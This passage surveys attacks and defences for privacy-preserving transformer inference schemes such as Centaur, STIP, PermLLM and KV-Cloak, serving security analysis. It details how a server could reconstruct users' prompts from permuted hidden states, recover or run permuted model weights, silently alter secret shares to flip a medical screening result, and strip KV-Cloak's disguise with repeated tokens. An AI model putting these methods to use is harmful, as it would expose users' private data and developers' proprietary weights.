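The vocabulary-matching attack works only if different prompts produce different hidden states. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that this is almost always true of decoders, even for the hidden state of the last token alone.

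In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the last hidden states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. The operations in a transformer are smooth enough for this function to be real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of landing in. They construct one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. They then prove that training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

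They don't consider shuffled hidden states, but the argument seems to extend to them. For each permutation, the weights for which two prompts give the same entries up to that reordering form a set of measure zero, as long as some choice of weights gives the two prompts entries that differ by more than their order. There are finitely many permutations, so the union of these sets also has measure zero.

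The theorem rules out exact matches, but rounding errors could still make two very close hidden states indistinguishable, so the measured distances are more useful to an attacker. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no matches in any of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 small and Gemma3-1B, again without a match.

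The recovery method SipIt also works one token at a time but uses gradients to choose the next guess. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 small without error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with about 65 minutes for guesses in random order. It also recovered every prompt from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights reduced to four bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

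The method of Thomas and colleagues stops at the first guess below its threshold. Nikolaou and colleagues mistakenly write that it has to test the whole vocabulary before choosing a token.

Later layers don't offer much protection either. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from a model's internal states. The tests included medical dialogues, which a hospital would want to protect. Only some of the attacks had access to the model's weights.

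Shuffled values can also be matched by sending the same prompt repeatedly. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method to correctly pair about 98% or more of the entries between differently shuffled copies, although they aimed to steal the weights rather than recover prompts. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) includes vocabulary matching among the attacks that a new defence has to withstand.

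Recovering a prompt from one hidden state is much harder than recovering it from the states of all its tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last state identifies the prompt in principle, but SipIt needs the state at every position. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to recover only the meaning of a prompt from a single state of 2,048 numbers. A small network turns the state into 48 vectors, which another model takes as input in place of words. Centaur's server doesn't have this difficulty, because it reconstructs the hidden state of every token in every layer.

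## What the server learns about the weights, and what collusion or cheating adds

Centaur hides the developer's weights from the server by permuting them. Luo and colleagues put the server's chance of recovering most of the original matrices at $1/d!$, where $d$ is the width of the model, and its chance for the two feed-forward matrices at $1/(d!\,k!)$, where $k$ is the width of the feed-forward network's hidden layer. In BERT-base, $d$ is 768 and $k$ is 3,072, so the server has almost no chance of guessing the order at random.

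But the server doesn't need the original order to use the model. Take a tiny network with two hidden entries, and swap them along with their weights:

$$5\,\text{GELU}(2x) + 7\,\text{GELU}(3x) = 7\,\text{GELU}(3x) + 5\,\text{GELU}(2x)$$

A transformer likewise gives the same answer to every prompt under all 768! orders of its hidden state, so $1/d!$ is the chance of picking one particular copy out of 768! that work equally well. The original order matters only to someone who wants to combine the weights with other files that use it, such as an adapter (a small set of extra weights for a special task).

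### Running the model without the developer

The server holds nearly every matrix in the model, and multiplying these matrices in sequence cancels the permutations. With BERT, the server lacks the position vectors and the biases $b_Q$, $b_K$ and $b_V$ of the queries, keys and values. It can find the position vectors by comparing prompts, as described earlier, and it can work out what it needs to know about the biases from the activations it reconstructs.

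The server can do without $b_K$, which only adds terms that are the same across a whole row of scores. Softmax ignores such terms.

To find $b_Q$, the server puts the reconstructed scores back in order and multiplies them by 8 to undo the division. It then subtracts the scores it computed without biases, and finally subtracts each row's mean. This leaves $b_Q\cdot(k_j - \bar{k})$ in column $j$, where $k_j$ is the key of token $j$ without its bias and $\bar{k}$ is the average of these keys. The server knows all of these keys, so a 128-token prompt gives it 128 equations for the 64 unknown entries of $b_Q$ in each head, which is normally enough to solve for them.

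Each row of attention weights sums to one, so $b_V$ adds the same vector to every token's attention output. The server sees the hidden states before and after this step, so it can find the vector by subtraction. It might still lack the final classifier's biases, one number per class, but it could set those with a few labelled examples.

After a few ordinary prompts, a semi-honest server could thus run BERT by itself. With LLaMA, which has no such biases, it could run the layers straight away. GPT-2 uses its embedding table $W_E$ as its output layer, which gives the server the score of every possible next token in the normal order:

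$$(h\pi)(W_E\pi)^\top = hW_E^\top$$

Here $h$ is the last hidden state. The server could then generate text, fine-tune the model or sell a rival service. This is a deduction from Centaur's algorithms, and nobody appears to have published it as an attack.

Yuan and colleagues recognise the same danger in STIP and call it "model functionality leakage". In STIP, the server can use the permuted model only if it also obtains the embedding table and the input and output permutations, which a user has. Centaur's server already has the embedding table with permuted columns and doesn't need $\pi$ to use the model.

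### Models fine-tuned from public weights

The server may also be able to find the original order. Yuan and colleagues built both of their services by fine-tuning open models, whose weights anyone can download.

The server can find $\pi$ by comparing each column of its permuted embedding table with each column of the public one, which takes only 590,000 comparisons. Suppose fine-tuning changed every column by 10% of its length, and different columns are unrelated and about equally long. The distance to the matching column is then 0.1 column lengths, while the distance to any other is about 1.4. The server can then undo $\pi$ in the first feed-forward matrix and match its columns in the same way to find $\pi_f$, the permutation inside the feed-forward network.

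*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem on users' own devices, where trusted hardware runs the light layers and sends disguised weights to an ordinary graphics processor. The paper identifies similarity of direction as a weakness shared by existing lightweight disguises. Reordering and scaling columns both have this weakness because they leave each column's direction unchanged.

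If the server had the original order, it could subtract the public weights and see exactly what the developer's training changed. It could also put every client's hidden states back in their normal order and apply inversion networks trained on the public model to them.

### Recovering shuffled weights with queries

In *Shuffling is Not Enough*, Kim and Lee (2026) attack permuted weights from the client's side. Their main target is SAFHIRE, which uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers. The client sends an encrypted activation, and the server multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, shuffles the result and returns it. The client decrypts the shuffled numbers, applies the nonlinear function, encrypts the output and sends it back for the next layer.

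The client may send any input it likes. If it sends a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the result is one column of $W$, plus the bias. Suppose the layer has no bias and its weights are:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&5\\-1&3\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The input $(1, 0)$ selects the first column. The client might receive $(4.1, 1.9, -0.8)$ because decryption leaves a little noise. The noise must stay below half the gap between permitted values, or SAFHIRE itself would give wrong results. The client can therefore round to $(4, 2, -1)$ and sort to get $(-1, 2, 4)$, the exact entries of the first column.

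For a layer with $d$ inputs, this takes $d$ queries, plus one all-zero query to find the entries of the bias. Kim and Lee recovered the sorted columns of all 21 convolutional layers of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with 5,712 queries and no errors. In simulations, the method also worked on eight larger image classifiers and on all 37 linear layers of ViT-B/16, a transformer for images. Using a new permutation for every query did not change the accuracy, because sorting discards the order.

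Sorted columns don't make a working model, because they don't show which entries belong to the same row. But Kim and Lee also report that SAFHIRE keeps its permutations fixed within a session. In the example, the input $(0, 1)$ would then return $(0, 5, 3)$ after rounding, in the same order as before. The client could skip the sorting and put the two results side by side:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&5\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

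This is the whole matrix with its rows reordered. If the client did this for every layer in one session, the permutations would cancel between layers and the client would have a working copy of the model. Kim and Lee don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their description.

Even sorted columns are enough to identify a model. Kim and Lee used the lengths of the columns as a fingerprint and told apart all 190 pairs among 20 separately trained copies of ResNet-20. They also correctly matched 15 fine-tuned models to the models they were tuned from. For the larger ResNet-50, the distance between a model and its fine-tuned version was 1.38, compared with 1,106 between two separately trained versions.

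Using the column lengths to train an imitation of the model improved the imitation's accuracy by up to 3.1 percentage points. However, column lengths from an unrelated model helped almost as much, so most of the gain did not come from the leak.

Even with noise at 100 times SAFHIRE's normal limit, the attacker identified all 20 models. At 1,000 times the limit, it identified only one, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 82% to 59%.

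SAFHIRE relied on differential privacy, which limits how much the output can reveal about which of two similar inputs produced it. Kim and Lee point out that this guarantee applies to two inputs to the same model, whereas an attacker who wants the weights is trying to distinguish between models given the same input.

Kim and Lee say their theorem does not give a client a meaningful attack on Centaur or STIP. One of their reasons, that both systems compute in floating point, is wrong for Centaur, but the conclusion holds because Centaur's client sees only the final answer. Centaur's server, however, can use the fingerprints. It already has the permuted matrices, so it can measure their columns without sending any queries and find out which public model the developer started from.

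### What each coalition gains

The table shows what the parties in Centaur could learn by pooling their information, with the server alone for comparison.

| Who pools information | Prompts | Weights | Do Luo and colleagues assume it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server alone | can look up the tokens in its embedding table | a working copy in a secret order | no |
| Developer and server | every prompt, activation and answer, by adding shares | everything, if the developer hands it over | yes |
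| Client and server | other clients' hidden states in their normal order | the original order, except inside the feed-forward network | yes, to protect the weights |
| Client and developer | only that client's own prompt | everything, if the developer hands it over | no |

The developer gains most from colluding with the server, because on its own the developer sees only random-looking numbers. The two companies could also combine their shares long afterwards if they had kept them. A merger, a court order to both companies or a break-in at both would also bring the shares together.

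The client knows $\pi$, so together with the server it can put most of the weights back in their original order. The client also dealt the multiplication triples, so it can remove the masks from the queries and keys of its own prompts and calculate the biases directly. This is mainly a convenience for the server, which can already run the model. The risk is greater for other clients, because the developer gives the same $\pi$ to every client using the same copy of the weights.

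The client and the developer learn nothing about other clients, because the developer has only one share of those clients' activations and each client deals triples only for its own prompts.

A server willing to cheat may not need to collude with anyone. Yuan and colleagues warn that it could obtain STIP's permutations by posing as a user. The same attack would work in Centaur, where one of the server operator's employees might only need to open an account.

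### Changing a share unnoticed

Suppose the server adds an error $e$ to its share of a secret $x$. When the shares are added, the result is:

$$x_0 + (x_1 + e) = x + e$$

Nobody can tell that anything is wrong, because $x_1 + e$ looks just as random as $x_1$.

Suppose a hospital uses BERT to screen for a disease, and the shared answer is −1.2 for "disease" and 0.9 for "no disease". If the server adds 5 (327,680 in fixed-point encoding) to its share of the first number, the hospital gets 3.8 for "disease" and calls the patient in. The server can do this to every patient without knowing the real answers. A dishonest developer can alter answers in the same way but still can't read the prompts.

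The usual protection is an authentication tag. For every secret $x$, the parties also hold shares of $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ is a random key that they hold only as shares, so neither knows it. If the server adds $e$ to $x$, it must also add $\alpha e$ to the tag to avoid detection, so it has to guess $\alpha$.

For example, let $x = 5$ and $\alpha = 7$, modulo the prime 101. The tag is 35. If the server changes $x$ to 6, the tag should be 42, and the server has one chance in 101 of guessing that it must add 7 to the tag.

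To check an opened value, each company multiplies it by its share of $\alpha$ and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. The two differences must add up to zero. Both companies commit to their differences before revealing them, so neither can adjust its own to make the sum zero.

In arithmetic modulo $2^{64}$, if the error $e$ is $2^{63}$, then $\alpha e$ is 0 when $\alpha$ is even and $2^{63}$ when $\alpha$ is odd, so the server can guess $\alpha e$ correctly half the time. Protocols can prevent this by using extra bits for the tags.

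Tags work well with additions and matrix products, because they add up in the same way as the values and the dealer can supply triples with tags attached. They would not be enough for Centaur, because the developer can't see whether the server applied GELU or something else at a nonlinear step, and tags would only detect changes made to the result afterwards.

### The cost of malicious security

A protocol with malicious security protects against parties that break its rules. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes one for BERT and GPT-2 that uses three computing parties, one of which may be dishonest. If a check fails, the protocol stops, so a dishonest party can still block the service.

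Mosformer uses replicated sharing, in which each of the three parties holds two of the three shares. Both of the other parties hold the share that a party is missing, so it can compare their copies before using them. Mosformer also uses authentication tags to detect errors in comparisons and table lookups. This protection requires the client to trust that no two of the three parties collude, because any two can reconstruct everything.

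Cheng and colleagues used the original 2017 transformer, which is simpler than BERT, to compare the speed of their design with two older ones that offer the same kind of security. One of these, Falcon, was built for image classifiers, so they added a softmax to it.

| System | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 400 megabits per second | Traffic | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privformer | 95.5 s | 216.3 s | 6.4 GB | 13,524 |
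| Falcon with softmax | 62.5 s | 203.2 s | 2.7 GB | 62,934 |
| Mosformer | 18.2 s | 51.6 s | 1.5 GB | 5,278 |

The number of rounds would be a problem over long distances. If each message took 40 milliseconds to arrive, Mosformer would spend about three and a half minutes waiting.

Cheng and colleagues also report that Mosformer is 1.2 to 9 times as fast as semi-honest systems such as BOLT, BumbleBee and SHAFT. But the comparison counts only the online phase, and Mosformer has a third computing party and uses 16-bit or 32-bit numbers for many nonlinear steps, so the result doesn't show that malicious security adds no running time. A better indication of the slowdown is that Privformer takes about five times as long as Ditto, a semi-honest system that also has three computing parties.

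Centaur's developer and server would need a third company to adopt Mosformer. Cheng and colleagues wrote that malicious security for transformers with only two computing parties was an open problem.

### Dishonest dealers

A dealer can also cheat. Suppose it hands out a triple with $C = AB + \Delta$ instead of $C = AB$. The companies follow Beaver's method correctly and get:

$$Z = XY + \Delta$$

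The dealer can add an error of its choice to the product, and the shares still look random. An outside dealer could use this to make the answers wrong.

In Centaur, the client is the dealer and has no reason to spoil its own answers, but it might want the weights. By choosing $\Delta$, it can shift the activations in any layer and see how the answer changes. Kim and Lee mention an earlier attack, SEEK, that used similar shifts and about 500 million queries to extract the weights of an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. Centaur takes an estimated 40 seconds, roughly, per BERT-base prompt on a 200-megabit network, so running that many queries one after another would take more than 600 years. To finish sooner, a client would have to run a great many at once, which the companies would surely notice.

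The companies can test a triple by asking for a second one, $A'$, $B$ and $C'$, with the same $B$. Once they have both, they choose a random number $r$ together and open $D = rA - A'$, which reveals nothing about $A$ because $A'$ masks it. If both triples are correct, then:

$$rC - C' = rAB - A'B = DB$$

Each company can compute its share of $rC - C' - DB$ without further messages, and the two shares must add up to zero. If the dealer added $\Delta$ to $C$ and $\Delta'$ to $C'$, the sum is $r\Delta - \Delta'$. The dealer chose both errors before it knew $r$, so it could pass only by a lucky guess. As with tags, arithmetic modulo $2^{64}$ requires some extra bits. The test uses up $A'$ and $C'$, so a client would have to upload about twice as much material.

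In Mosformer, each party in turn acts as dealer for the other two and gives them keys for function secret sharing. The keys stand for a long list with a 1 at one secret position and zeros elsewhere. A dishonest dealer could use a number other than 1 or lie about the position.

The receiving parties first verify that the list has at most one nonzero entry. They then open the sum of the entries, which must be 1. Finally, they multiply each entry by its position, add up the products and subtract the total from the position the dealer gave them. If the 1 is at position 4 and the dealer said 3, the result is −1 instead of 0, and the protocol stops.

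These checks run before the prompt arrives, but they still take time and bandwidth. Cheng and colleagues found that for 100,000 table lookups at 1 gigabit per second, the preparation took 1.4 seconds and 21 MB of traffic, while the lookups themselves took 0.3 seconds and 5.3 MB. At the same rate, preparing the 4.7 million GELU evaluations in a BERT-base prompt would take about a minute and 1 GB of traffic.

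## Ways to reduce the leak

The server can read prompts because it sees the real activations of every token and can run guesses through its own copy of the model. Lower-overhead fixes make the activations less precise or shuffle them more thoroughly. Stronger fixes hide some or all of the activations from the server, but they require more network traffic, more machines or trust in a chip maker.

### Noise, random prefixes and quantization

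Thomas and colleagues tested several ways to alter the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B to reduce the leak. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 to every entry of the token vectors. Separately, they put a random vector in front of the prompt, which changes all the later hidden states through attention. They also quantized the model, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16.

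They then ran the vocabulary-matching attack on 1,000 prompts and scored the recovered text with ROUGE-L, from 0 to 1. The table shows the attack's best score over six layers. "Shuffled" means that every hidden state has its own secret order and the tokens are also out of order. Performance is the model's score on LiveBench, a general test of language, reasoning and mathematics, relative to the unchanged model's.

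| Change | Attack score, normal order | Attack score, shuffled | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector first | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit quantization | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

With shuffling, noise of 0.01 almost stopped the attack without measurably lowering the model's LiveBench scores, which vary by a few percent anyway. Noise of 0.1 ruined the model. Quantization helped little, because the attacker can run the same quantized model.

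Thomas and colleagues suggest that noise of 0.01 might repair STIP and Centaur. They also warn that resisting their attack is necessary but not sufficient for security, since a better attack might succeed.

Centaur would not get the benefit in the "shuffled" column, because its server can compare hidden states entry by entry without sorting them. Its case is equivalent to the normal order, where noise of 0.01 leaves a score of 0.93.

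A little geometry explains why noise does so little there. Suppose the vectors of two tokens are a distance $D$ apart, and the server sees one of them with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every entry. It confuses them only if the noise moves the vector more than halfway towards the other one, which has probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $D$ is 1, noise of 0.01 would have to be 50 standard deviations out. Even with noise of 0.1, the chance is only about one in 3.5 million. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services*, found that token vectors are very sparse in the space available to them, and they name this as one reason why prompts are so exposed.

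Sorting removes much of that distance. For example, the vectors (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) are 1.13 apart, but they are identical once sorted. An attacker who has to sort the vectors is therefore much more likely to mistake one for another.

The random vector reduces the leak even less in Centaur, because the server reconstructs that vector along with the others before the first layer and can then prepend it to its own guesses.

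The score of 0.07 may also be partly due to a weakness in the attack. Thomas and colleagues got the same score when they shuffled only the tokens and left the entries of each hidden state in their normal order. With 50 tokens, that shuffle only forces the attacker to compare each guess with up to 50 hidden states. The attack follows a single guess at a time, so one early wrong match probably spoils everything after it. An attack that kept several candidates might do much better. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, Thomas and colleagues are also less hopeful about noise, calling the attack effective against "various permutation and noise-based defenses".

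Blending activations has a similar weakness. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) tested a defence that mixes each activation with a secret decoy from an earlier batch, in models split between several machines. Attackers recovered at most 1.48% of documents without a mistake, but they recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens, which would be enough to understand most medical records.

### New permutations for every prompt

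If noise works only when the server has to sort, Centaur needs a new permutation for every hidden state. The developer could draw a new $\pi$ for each prompt, but would then have to send the server a newly permuted copy of the weights. For BERT-base, each copy is about 440 MB at 32 bits per weight, which is more than all the traffic the two companies exchange for a 128-token prompt.

Shuffling the shares, as PermLLM does, would add less overhead. The developer would hold a new order for each row, and the client would supply the random material. The server would normalise each shuffled vector, then the developer and server would restore the order and apply LayerNorm's $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The attention scores would need to be shuffled in the same way, because a decoder's mask reveals the order of $\pi_s$.

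Counted as before, traffic in a layer of BERT-base would fall from 30 to 25.5 MiB, because the companies would no longer need triples to shuffle the scores and values. The number of rounds would rise from 11 to 14. Most of the burden would fall on the client, whose upload of random material would grow from 54 to roughly 170 MiB per prompt. This would take well over two minutes on a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second.

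New permutations without noise would not protect the prompt, because the vocabulary-matching attack can still sort the entries. Zheng and colleagues name the non-standard security assumption behind random permutations as the main limitation of PermLLM.

Shuffling in a new order each time does not reliably protect the weights either. Li and colleagues studied systems in which the client sees the shuffled activations, and had the client send the same prompt thousands of times. Truncation on shares causes random errors in the last digit, so the results differ slightly each time. The client can still match their entries, and the differences give it new equations for the weights, which identical results would not.

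The attack on GPT-2 took about 49,000 queries, which would cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The stolen model had a perplexity of 47.9, compared with 21.1 for the original, and at most six minutes of fine-tuning lowered it to 21.2. Centaur's server doesn't need this attack because it already holds the permuted weights.

### Repeated tokens and KV-Cloak

The number of possible permutations can also be a poor guide to security when the attacker chooses the input. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, showed this with KV-Cloak, a defence that *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) introduced for the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. KV-Cloak disguises a block of $b$ value vectors, the rows of $V$, as follows:

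$$C = SP(VM + A)$$

$A$ adds a secret marker to one row. $P$ shuffles the rows, and the system later uses the marker to restore their order. The secret matrix $S$ mixes the rows, and the secret matrix $M$ rotates the columns. KV-Cloak draws a new $P$ for every block but reuses $S$, $M$ and the marker.

If the attacker sends a prompt that repeats one token, all the rows of $V$ in the first layer are the same. For example, suppose there are three rows of (2, 1) and, ignoring the rotation, the marker adds (5, 5) to one of them, making it (7, 6). The six ways to shuffle the rows give only three different results, because only the position of (7, 6) can change. With 16 rows, about 21 trillion permutations give only 16 results.

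The attacker collects all of these results and subtracts one from another. The repeated rows cancel:

$$C_i - C_j = (s_i - s_j)a^\top$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are columns of $S$, and $a$ is the marker. The attacker can use such differences and the known token to solve for the marker, the columns of $S$ and the rotation $M$. It can then remove the disguise from other people's blocks and look up their value vectors in a table made with the public model.

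Seeing all 16 results takes about 54 blocks on average, or 866 tokens. In tests on 100 sets of secrets, a prompt of 1,024 tokens was enough in 60 cases, and one of 2,048 tokens was enough in all 100. Yi and colleagues then attacked 3,000 real user prompts with 11 models. They recovered every token in every complete block, but not the order of the tokens within a block. When they tried to restore the order with a language model, it put 29% of the tokens in the right position and got one of 602 prompts exactly right.

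Unordered tokens can still reveal a secret. In 100 invented requests, each containing a password, card number, name or similar detail, the attack picked the right value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

When Yi and colleagues replaced $S$, $M$ and the marker, the attacker's old solution recovered only 0.4% of the tokens. A new calibration brought this back to 100%. Changing the secrets for every request would therefore stop an attacker from using its own prompt to read somebody else's.

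Yi and colleagues showed much less for PermLLM. They sent repeated tokens through its LayerNorm protocol, sorted the entries of each row, and found only $b$ distinguishable arrangements of the rows. They did not recover any prompts from PermLLM or test Centaur. Repeating a token would not reveal Centaur's $\pi$ directly, because it makes the rows equal but leaves the entries within each row different.

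Yi and colleagues propose ordinary authenticated encryption for stored keys and values. Protecting a prompt's cache this way took 103 to 555 milliseconds, compared with about 33 for KV-Cloak. This is a good solution for storage, but it does not help at a nonlinear step, where somebody has to compute on the numbers.

### Splitting the tokens between machines

*Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives each machine the hidden states of only some of the tokens. LayerNorm, the projections and the feed-forward network process each token separately, so a machine can apply them to its own tokens without data from the other machines. For attention, each machine in a second set combines the queries of one group of tokens with the keys and values of another.

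Softmax needs the whole row of scores, but the machines can compute it in parts. For part $k$, let $m_k$ be the largest score, $e_k$ the sum of the exponentials after subtracting $m_k$, and $u_k$ the attention output for that part alone. If $m$ is the largest score in the whole row, the exact output is:

$$\frac{\sum_k e^{m_k - m}\, e_k\, u_k}{\sum_k e^{m_k - m}\, e_k}$$

The protection comes from the gaps between a machine's tokens. Suppose a machine has the hidden states of tokens 1 and 6 in Gemma-2-2B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens. To use token 6's hidden state, it must try combinations of tokens 2 to 6 together, which takes up to $256{,}000^5$, or about $10^{27}$, attempts.

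This figure assumes that the attacker tries every combination. In the original attack, a language model reduced the search to about 100 guesses per token. At that rate, five tokens would take $10^{10}$ attempts. A thousand machines running at the original attack's speed could finish in about three days, so gaps need to be much longer than five tokens.

Thomas and colleagues also tested settings with longer gaps. If eight machines take turns with eight tokens at a time, each gap is 56 tokens long, which is too long to search even with a good language model. In this setting, a network trained to fill in the missing text from first-layer states scored 0.22 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.70 when four machines took one token at a time.

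But each machine can read its own tokens outright. With a 128-token prompt and eight machines, each machine sees two passages of eight consecutive tokens, which could contain a patient's name and diagnosis.

Thomas and colleagues measured 0.74 seconds for Cascade to run BERT-base over a wide-area network with eight token-holding machines, compared with 0.09 seconds without protection and 33.9 seconds for PUMA. Cascade's traffic was 76 MB, about a fifth of the amount calculated for Centaur. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 took 22.7 seconds with the tokens split in two.

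Cascade's main drawback is the number of parties it needs. With eight token holders, attention requires another 64 roles, and Thomas and colleagues ran all 72 on 18 machines. The client has to trust that the operators don't pool their tokens, which is harder to arrange with many companies than with two. Every machine also has the model's weights, so Cascade does not suit a developer who wants to keep them secret. Nobody seems to have published an attack on it since.

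### Revealing only GELU

GELU acts on each number separately, so the companies could shuffle all the inputs to GELU together, across tokens as well as within them. In BERT-base, the server would see 393,216 numbers per layer with no sign of which token each belonged to. Softmax and LayerNorm depend on which numbers form a row, so the companies would have to compute both on shares.

Thomas and colleagues did not break this kind of unrestricted permutation, and no later attack appears to have recovered prompts from it. They suggest it as a possible basis for a future scheme.

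Short prompts to a decoder still look risky. The server could guess the first token of a ten-token prompt to GPT-2 and calculate that token's 3,072 inputs to GELU. If the guess is right, all 3,072 values must be among the 30,720 that the server sees.

If the values are spread evenly between −5 and 5, and the server allows ten steps of rounding error in either direction, a wrong value has a match by chance about 63% of the time. The chance that even 100 wrong values all have matches is about $10^{-20}$. The server could therefore confirm the first token and go on to the second.

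With 128 tokens, almost any value would have a match, so this test would fail. But real activations are not spread evenly, so large, rare values might still reveal a token. Nobody has tested this estimate.

The saving is also modest. SHAFT needs 10.5 GB of traffic for a BERT-base prompt, and revealing only GELU would reduce this to about 6.4 GB.

### Keeping all activations hidden

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) recommends treating the hidden states of a model's last layer as at least as sensitive as the text. For a hospital, this suggests using a protocol that never reconstructs them. The companies can compute every nonlinear step on shares, as the systems described earlier do. This eliminates the leak from activations as long as the two companies don't collude.

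It does not protect the weights if the server still has Centaur's permuted copy. To protect them, the developer would have to split the weights into shares as well, which would again require a multiplication triple for every projection.

Trusted hardware is the faster alternative. The developer would send its share over an encrypted connection to a trusted execution environment in the server's processor. The program inside would add the shares, apply the function and split the result into shares again, while the server's other software would have access only to shares. Traffic would stay about the same, and the program would process about 9.5 million numbers per BERT-base prompt, which is a small load for a processor.

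The hardware can also prove to the developer which program it is running. This would prevent a dishonest server from replacing GELU with another function, which authentication tags alone can't do.

In return, the client has to trust the chip maker, the program, and the chip's resistance to physical attacks and side channels, such as timing differences. The developer and the server must still not collude, because they could add their shares outside the trusted hardware. A client who trusts the hardware this far could also trust it to run the whole model. The best reason to keep the shares is that the trusted program can stay small while ordinary graphics processors compute the matrix products.

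Designs that send disguised activations to the graphics processor are riskier than those that send fresh additive shares, which avoid the leaks described here. Yi and colleagues mention an attack by Saini and colleagues that identifies reused noise by sending all-zero inputs and inputs with a single 1. *SpliTEE* (2026) uses differential privacy to protect the inputs sent to the processor. It reports that when a network was trained to turn these masked inputs back into prompts, inputs from the end of the model revealed less than earlier ones.

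| Repair | What it hides from the server | Main cost | Attacks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.01 in Centaur's fixed order | very little | almost none | score of 0.93 in the equivalent test |
| New order for every hidden state | only the order | about three times the client's upload of random material | at least 97.6% of prompts recovered |
| New orders and noise of 0.01 | most of the text, against the known attack | the same | score of 0.07; stronger attacks untested |
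| 4-bit quantization | little | 8% of performance | scores of 0.71 to 0.88 |
| Cascade | all but a few passages from each machine | many separate operators, weights known to all | none found |
| Revealing only GELU, fully shuffled | which token each number belongs to | about 6.4 GB per prompt with SHAFT | none published, but short prompts look risky |
| All steps on shares | all activations | 0.9 GB plus keys, up to 10.5 GB | none without collusion |
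| Nonlinear steps in trusted hardware | all activations | trust in the chip and its maker | attacks on related designs that reuse masks |
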